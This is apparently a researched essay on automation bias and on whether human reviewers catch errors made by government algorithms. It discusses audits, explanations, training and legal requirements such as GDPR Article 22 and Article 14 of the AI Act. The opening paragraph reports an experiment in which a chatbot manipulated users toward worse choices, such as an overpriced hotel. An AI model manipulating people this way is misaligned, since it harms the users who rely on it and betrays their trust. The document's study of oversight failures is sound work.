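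By contrast, in *AI Watchdog* (2026), people who had to write a reply to warnings about a manipulative chatbot did not do detectably better than people who got no warnings. The experiment had 150 people plan a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for instance by steering them towards an overpriced hotel. They followed its steering 71.7% of the time without warnings and 53.7% when a second program warned them as it happened, with no reply required. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from warnings that required a reply. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 experiment on mental health emergencies in which forcing failed to counter biased AI advice.

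Data on the confirmation tree show a drawback to making people answer first. Once people have committed to an answer, they tend to reject the machine's correct advice as well as its mistakes. This helps if they are more accurate than the machine, but otherwise it may replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

### Explanations that make errors easier to find

An explanation can help a reviewer by making the machine's answer quicker to check. In the earlier incentive model, this reduced effort makes checking worthwhile at a lower error rate. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) takes a similar view, treating cognitive forcing and explanations as ways of changing how much effort it takes a person to think.

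Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes experiments in which people solved mazes with a route suggested by an AI. Highlighting the route on the maze reduced over-reliance on hard mazes, because people could see at a glance whether it ran into a wall. Complex explanations made no difference on hard mazes, because they also took a lot of work to follow. On easy mazes, even simple explanations made no difference, presumably because people could already check the route easily.

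An explanation that only argues for the answer can make people trust the machine without helping them test it. This seems to have happened when DeepMind's workers saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. Berger and colleagues likewise found no consistent sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice, but they were three percentage points more accurate with the confirmation tree. Across 16 comparisons with explained advice, the tree gave better results in 11, about the same in two and worse in three. The three worse results came from spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and made poor tiebreakers.

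A link to the employer's entry, with the employer's telephone number, would let a benefits official find out whether a worker really resigned. A message that the claimant is "87% likely to be ineligible", or a paragraph justifying that figure, would help her little. This is only a reasonable inference from experiments on mazes and fact-checking. Ziadeh and Knoche found that studies contradict each other on most kinds of explanation. For example, showing people evidence against a recommendation made them feel better informed in some studies but only added to their mental workload in others. Too few of the studies tested the people who would use the system.

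### Training, accountability and a second pair of eyes

Seeing a machine fail tends to affect people more strongly than seeing it work, which is a reason to include failures in training. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested training about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced commission errors in a simulated flight but not omission errors. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check, but nothing prompts her to look when the machine gives no alert. She would need a routine of checking even without an alert, or regular practice with planted errors, which airports provide through threat image projection.

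Training people to think differently has had mixed results even in tasks that don't involve a machine. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who were taught about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes on written cases. But in another experiment, training in cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

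In the same flight experiment, two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. This suggests that crew members either missed the same events or relied on each other to look. An agency that pays for a second signature could therefore double its spending on review without catching more errors. In the confirmation tree, by contrast, the second person sees only disputed cases and judges them separately.

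Managers may also try to make reviewers more careful by holding them accountable for their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told professional pilots in simulated flights that they were accountable, but this did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that an employer can create the feeling. Pilots already answer for passengers' lives, so the same instruction might matter more to an official who never meets the claimant.

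When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to remember seeing evidence that had not been there. An official who has to explain in writing why she approved a refusal may likewise list, in good faith, checks that she never made. A record of which documents she opened would be better evidence of what she checked, though it would not prove it.

### Leaving the easy cases to the machine

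An agency can ask people to check fewer decisions instead of checking them all more carefully. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI decided 85% of the sentences and accuracy went up. If an office did the same with its claims and kept all its staff, they could spend nearly seven times as long on each remaining claim, but the office would lose this benefit if it cut staff instead.

The uncertain sentences left to people are harder. The unaided workers' majority vote was right about 71% of them, compared with 81% of all sentences. Officials who see only difficult claims also lose practice with ordinary ones, as Bainbridge warned. But they find errors often enough to stay alert, because the AI was wrong about two in five of the sentences it passed to them.

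Serious mistakes can still go unnoticed in the cases left to the machine. Judging by Jain and colleagues' figures, the AI was wrong about some 125 of the 1,638 sentences on which it was confident, more than half of all its errors. Asking the workers to also decide all 1,638 would have made the results worse, because they were less accurate than the AI on those sentences. The agency needs a way to find such errors without letting people overrule every answer.

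Random audits, in which experts decide a sample of cleared cases without seeing the software's answers, can do this. If a fault affects a share q of cleared cases, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A random sample of 3,000 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects one case in 1,000. At three minutes per case, the audit would take 150 hours, whereas checking 85,000 cleared claims would take 4,250 hours. The sample would have to be ten times as large to have the same chance of including a fault that affects one case in 10,000. Extra sampling of unusual claims can help find such rare faults, but the agency should keep the purely random sample as well, because it may be wrong about which claims are unusual.

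An audit of 3,000 claims out of 85,000 leaves more than 96% of the individual errors uncorrected. It protects people only if managers use its findings to correct the software and reopen similar cases. The auditors also need evidence from outside the software's records, such as a call to the employer. Mixing unlabelled audit cases into the ordinary queue would also keep staff in practice with easy claims.

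### Tests in the laboratory and at work

Most of the experiments on these remedies took place online or in simulators, and none in a government office. The table shows who took part.

| Remedy | People tested | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation tree | Doctors and members of the public | Calculations from earlier experiments |
| Evidence without a verdict, and division by confidence | Online workers | Real fact-checking task |
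| Flags instead of recommendations | Clinicians and non-experts | Online emergencies |
| Cognitive forcing | Mostly online workers | Meals, puzzles and chatbots |
| Explanations | Online workers and dermatologists | Mazes, reviews and medical images |
| Bias training and a second crew member | Crews and people alone | Simulated flights |
| Accountability | Professional pilots | Simulated flights |

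Threat image projection is the exception, because airports use it on screeners during their normal shifts. The trial with child protection workers also took place at work, but it tested whether access to an algorithm helped them, not whether a particular safeguard helped them catch its errors. Random audits have a sound statistical basis, but that doesn't show whether managers will act on the results.

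A benefits office could test most of these remedies itself. It could randomly assign officials to two groups, plant the same errors in the drafts both groups check, and give only one group the new procedure. After several months, it could compare how many errors each group caught, how many correct drafts each group made wrong, and how long the work took.

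## What the law requires of human reviewers

European, British and American rules on human review seldom require a benefits office to find out how many errors its reviewers catch. They mostly specify what reviewers must know and what powers they must have, and an office can meet many of these conditions even if its reviewers catch no errors.

### When following a score counts as an automated decision

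Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to the academic law blog Verfassungsblog (2023), it applies only when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person about as seriously. An example is a refusal of unemployment benefit that software sends by itself. The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets the article as a prohibition in principle, which protects people even if they never invoke it.

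An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. A government agency will usually need a law. Article 22 itself guarantees human intervention only when the decision is based on a contract or consent. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, and the GDPR's preamble, which is not binding by itself, lists human intervention among them. Estonian law therefore largely determines whether our dismissed worker can insist on speaking to an official.

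Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", not those a person really makes, so an agency has a reason to add a reviewer. To rule out token reviewers, guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. An official who confirms a draft after reading only the software's summary would fail this test, but the agency's log might record only that she confirmed it.

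An organisation can also try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work with another. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates credit scores and sells them to lenders. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the details secret, adding that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not explain it because only SCHUFA knew how it was calculated.

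The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". By the same reasoning, a company that sells fraud scores to a welfare agency could be making automated decisions, even if an official signs every letter.

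The court did not say how strong the reliance has to be. How often people agree with a score is a poor measure of reliance, because they might have made the same decision without the score, as the judge in Dane County usually did. It is also less clear how the ruling applies when one agency both runs the software and employs the official, because the court was concerned with a gap between separate organisations.

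In its 2025 advice, the EDPS calls for a "presumption of automation by default" where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. This means the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating by itself and put effective oversight in place. The EDPS says it is not interpreting the law, so an agency that ignores the advice does not necessarily break Article 22.

The advice would be most useful if agencies could rebut the presumption with evidence. Heavy reliance can be sensible when software is very accurate, and an agency can test whether its officials are still checking by planting errors in its drafts. Without such a test, managers could escape the presumption by encouraging officials to overrule the software more often, whether or not it was wrong.

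### What Article 14 requires, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has more detailed rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for deciding benefits, asylum claims and criminal cases. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must supply it in a form that lets overseers understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output and notice when it malfunctions. The provider must also enable them to disregard or reverse any output, stop the system safely and "remain aware" of automation bias.

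Article 14 mostly concerns what an overseer can know and do. It does not require her to open the evidence in every case, or in any particular share of cases. The agency that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, but an overseer could be well trained, have a working stop button and still approve every draft without reading it.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias arises in the agency, where managers decide how many cases an official handles and whether she gets into trouble for overruling the software. They also doubt that regulators can easily enforce the duty. To prove that an official was biased, a regulator would need to know what she should have decided, and many decisions have no agreed right answer.

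As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and it names no other. An overseer trained only about over-reliance might reject more correct outputs. Awareness of over-reliance may not prevent it either, since training about the bias did not reduce omission errors in simulated flights. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers providers' quality management.

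When AI identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 bars anyone from acting on the identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer confirms 20% of false matches and 80% of true ones. If their errors are independent, the two together confirm 4% of false matches and 64% of true ones. The second check therefore protects innocent people, but it also means the police miss more of the people they are looking for. However, EU or national lawmakers can drop the second check if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

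None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt until somebody significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A welfare agency that installs a system in 2026 and does not significantly change its design therefore has almost four years before it must comply with Article 14.

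Adding a reviewer will not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, under which human involvement "has no effect" on the classification. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft treats oversight as a condition for complying with the Act. An agency therefore gains nothing under the AI Act by appointing a nominal reviewer, whereas the GDPR gives it an incentive to do so. Homeland Security reasoned the opposite way when it exempted tools that only support an officer's decision. But the draft deals only with classification. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) says that guidance on the duties themselves is still to come.

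### Britain's safeguards and the duty to inquire

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. The new rules mostly allow them, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains the safeguards that have applied since 5 February 2026. If an organisation uses personal data to take a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, it must tell that person about the decision. It must also let them give their side, challenge the outcome and have a human step in.

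These rights do not apply if there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. In guidance written before the change, the UK's data protection regulator said that reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation, must have the authority and competence to go against it, and should weigh it against all the available data and other relevant factors. Unlike most of Article 14, this test covers what the reviewer does.

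The exemption could leave a claimant worse off with an ineffective reviewer than with no reviewer at all. If software refuses a claim by itself, the claimant can demand that a person look at it. The claimant loses that right if an official has already spent a few minutes on the claim and the department persuades the regulator that this involvement was meaningful. Other laws usually still allow an appeal against a refused benefit.

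British public law offers some protection when an official takes the decision herself. A public authority must ask itself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information it needs to answer it. In the leading case, *Tameside*, a newly elected council in the 1970s wanted to keep its selective grammar schools but had little time to choose pupils for them. The education secretary thought that this could not be done because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and he ordered the council to carry out an earlier plan to abolish selection. He lost in court because he had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

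Huq argues that an authority relying heavily on AI advice must find out whether the system suits the decision and how reliable it is, as well as establishing the facts of the case. This puts the burden on the organisation, which can test the software, rather than on an official reading one file, who cannot. A department that had never checked a sample of its fraud findings, as Michigan's agency apparently had not, would struggle to show that it had made reasonable inquiries. The duty would also be in tension with the rule of evidence under which English courts presume that a computer was working properly.

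This is an argument about how judges should apply the duty, and the current standard is lenient. A court will intervene only if it finds that no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq cites, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the standard is adequate because the more an authority depends on a system, the more it needs to know about it. Judges may already be moving towards closer scrutiny in immigration detention. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a recent case suggesting that the home secretary must sometimes inquire more thoroughly than lawyers had thought before detaining migrants.

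An authority can also break the law by narrowing its officials' choices. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of an official who has the power to choose among several outcomes but whose employer lets them only accept or reject an algorithm's recommendation. A claimant could challenge that arrangement without proving that the algorithm was wrong. But AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to combat the code* (2025) reports that, although UK government uses automated decisions widely, there have been very few legal challenges to them in ten years.

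### American rules for agencies and weapons

The White House budget office's 2025 rules, under which Homeland Security classified its AI tools, also put most of the burden on the agency. The agency's duties depend on how much a tool's output influences a decision, so it should not be able to avoid them just by having an official sign off. But the rules are instructions to agencies, not a statute, so a later administration can rewrite them, as this one rewrote its predecessor's. They also don't cover national security systems.

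*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as states building frameworks for government AI, with measures such as public inventories, impact assessments and human review. Spatola fears that legislators will assume a person is exercising judgement just because one is present. In his research, AI tools that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on them were worse at spotting even obvious errors. A state that tests its reviewers only in their first week might therefore overestimate how well they will catch errors later.

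Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined and does not require a person to approve each shot, because the right amount of judgement differs between a ship under missile attack and a planned air strike. The directive also requires realistic testing and training, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. Some operator-supervised defences that protect bases and ships from sudden attack are exempt from this review, and the exemption seems to cover Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes.

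The directive would have done little about the reported failure at Minab. It governs how weapons select and attack targets, but the error was in a database that people consulted long before anyone launched a missile. The law of war applies more directly to that error because it requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Worse, the policies lead officials and the public to accept faulty systems, because they believe somebody will catch the errors. When an error gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

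Suppose a legislature would reject fraud software that wrongly accuses ten of every 100 people it flags, but accepts it once the vendor promises that officials will review each accusation. If the officials catch one error in ten, nine of every 100 people flagged still face a false accusation. But the promise does harm only if the alternative was better. If the state's own investigators had been wrongly accusing 12 in every 100, even the poorly reviewed software is an improvement.

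Green's point about blame has some support. In September 2026, the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* called the law "patchy and confused" and concluded that companies developing AI have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use it. Those organisations are often less able than developers to find or prevent the faults, and an individual reviewer is less able still. The EDPS similarly wants organisations to respond to an error by examining the alerts, procedures and tools instead of making the reviewer a scapegoat.

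Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review these justifications, and the agency could adopt the system only with their approval. Agencies now tend to buy the software and appoint a reviewer first, and learn whether the oversight works after a scandal.

The main difficulty is the standard of proof. A town like Trelleborg cannot run a large trial for every system it buys, and an experiment with online workers is weak evidence of how its caseworkers would perform. Towns could share the cost of a trial, or start with a small pilot that includes planted errors. The standard may also be unequal, because nobody requires caseworkers to prove their accuracy before they decide claims by hand. If only the software has to pass a test, an agency may keep a worse system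 because it is older.

### What a reviewer offers besides accuracy

Even if all of Green's evidence is right, a claimant may still need a person to appeal to. An official who reviews a refusal on appeal is in a much better position to judge it than one who confirms every draft, because the claimant brings evidence that the software never had. Our dismissed worker can show her the firm's letter sacking him. She also sees only the cases that people dispute, so she can spend more time on each. This strongly supports the right to human intervention, but gives much weaker support for requiring a signature on every decision. The right also does little for people who never receive the notice, as happened to many of those Michigan accused.

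A person can also answer for a decision. A judge can ask an official why she refused a claim, and a minister can ask her manager why the error rate doubled. It may be better to hold the manager who chose and tested the system responsible than the official who had three minutes for each case. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a study by Sterz and colleagues, which help show when it is fair to blame the reviewer. The reviewer needs the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, real authority to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the job. An employer's speed targets can undermine those intentions even in a conscientious official.

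The most persuasive reply is that some errors can be corrected only by someone with the power to consider facts the software could not record. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 claims, correct 20 errors of this kind, and introduce 20 ordinary ones, such as misread payslips. The number of errors is unchanged, but the people with misread payslips can prove their case to almost anyone. The homeless jobseekers in Poland needed someone to consider facts that were not on the form, and their counsellors could do so only by manipulating the answers. Many people would also want a hearing before losing their income, even if it did not change the result.

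These replies justify giving someone the time and authority to listen, which a rule that merely requires an official to be involved does not provide. They are therefore compatible with Green's proposal, although the agency would have to measure not only accuracy but also how quickly a claimant can reach a reviewer and how often new evidence changes a decision, for example.

Banks (2026) adds in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends on relationships among people as well as on the reviewer and the computer system. Officials learn to recognise odd cases by talking to colleagues, and they can get faults fixed only if they can reach the developers. Banks worries that confident AI output will make professionals less inclined to ask each other for advice. Article 14 regulates what a provider builds into the system, so it does little to preserve those conversations.

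### Which requirements an auditor could test

An auditor could check compliance with most of these rules, but compliance often leaves open whether the review works.

| Requirement | Possible check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human intervention on request (EU and UK) | Submit test requests and time the replies | Whether the reviewer considers new evidence |
| Power to override or stop the system (EU) | Have an overseer reverse a test case | Whether she would notice a real error |
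| Awareness of automation bias (EU) | Question overseers about it | Whether awareness changes their decisions |
| Two separate confirmations of an identity (EU) | Inspect logs of who saw what, and when | Whether either person compared the faces carefully |
| Reasonable inquiry (UK) | Ask for the authority's evidence that the software is reliable | How many errors its officials catch |
| Appropriate human judgement over force (US) | Observe crews in realistic exercises | How much judgement is enough |

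A law that requires only that a human take the final decision is the easiest to satisfy, because a name on a form is enough to prove compliance. The British and European tests of meaningful involvement require more, but a regulator who uses job descriptions and training records to judge whether they are met will learn little about what reviewers do.

A better test would plant errors and measure how often reviewers catch them, and how often they wrongly override correct decisions. Legislators could require agencies to publish both rates, along with the software's error rate, without setting a pass mark. A pass mark that suited both parking fines and child protection would be hard to choose. A court could then compare an agency's claim that people check its decisions with a measurement of how well they do it. The EDPS describes a similar proposal by Laux for organisations to share the results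 of empirical tests of their human oversight.
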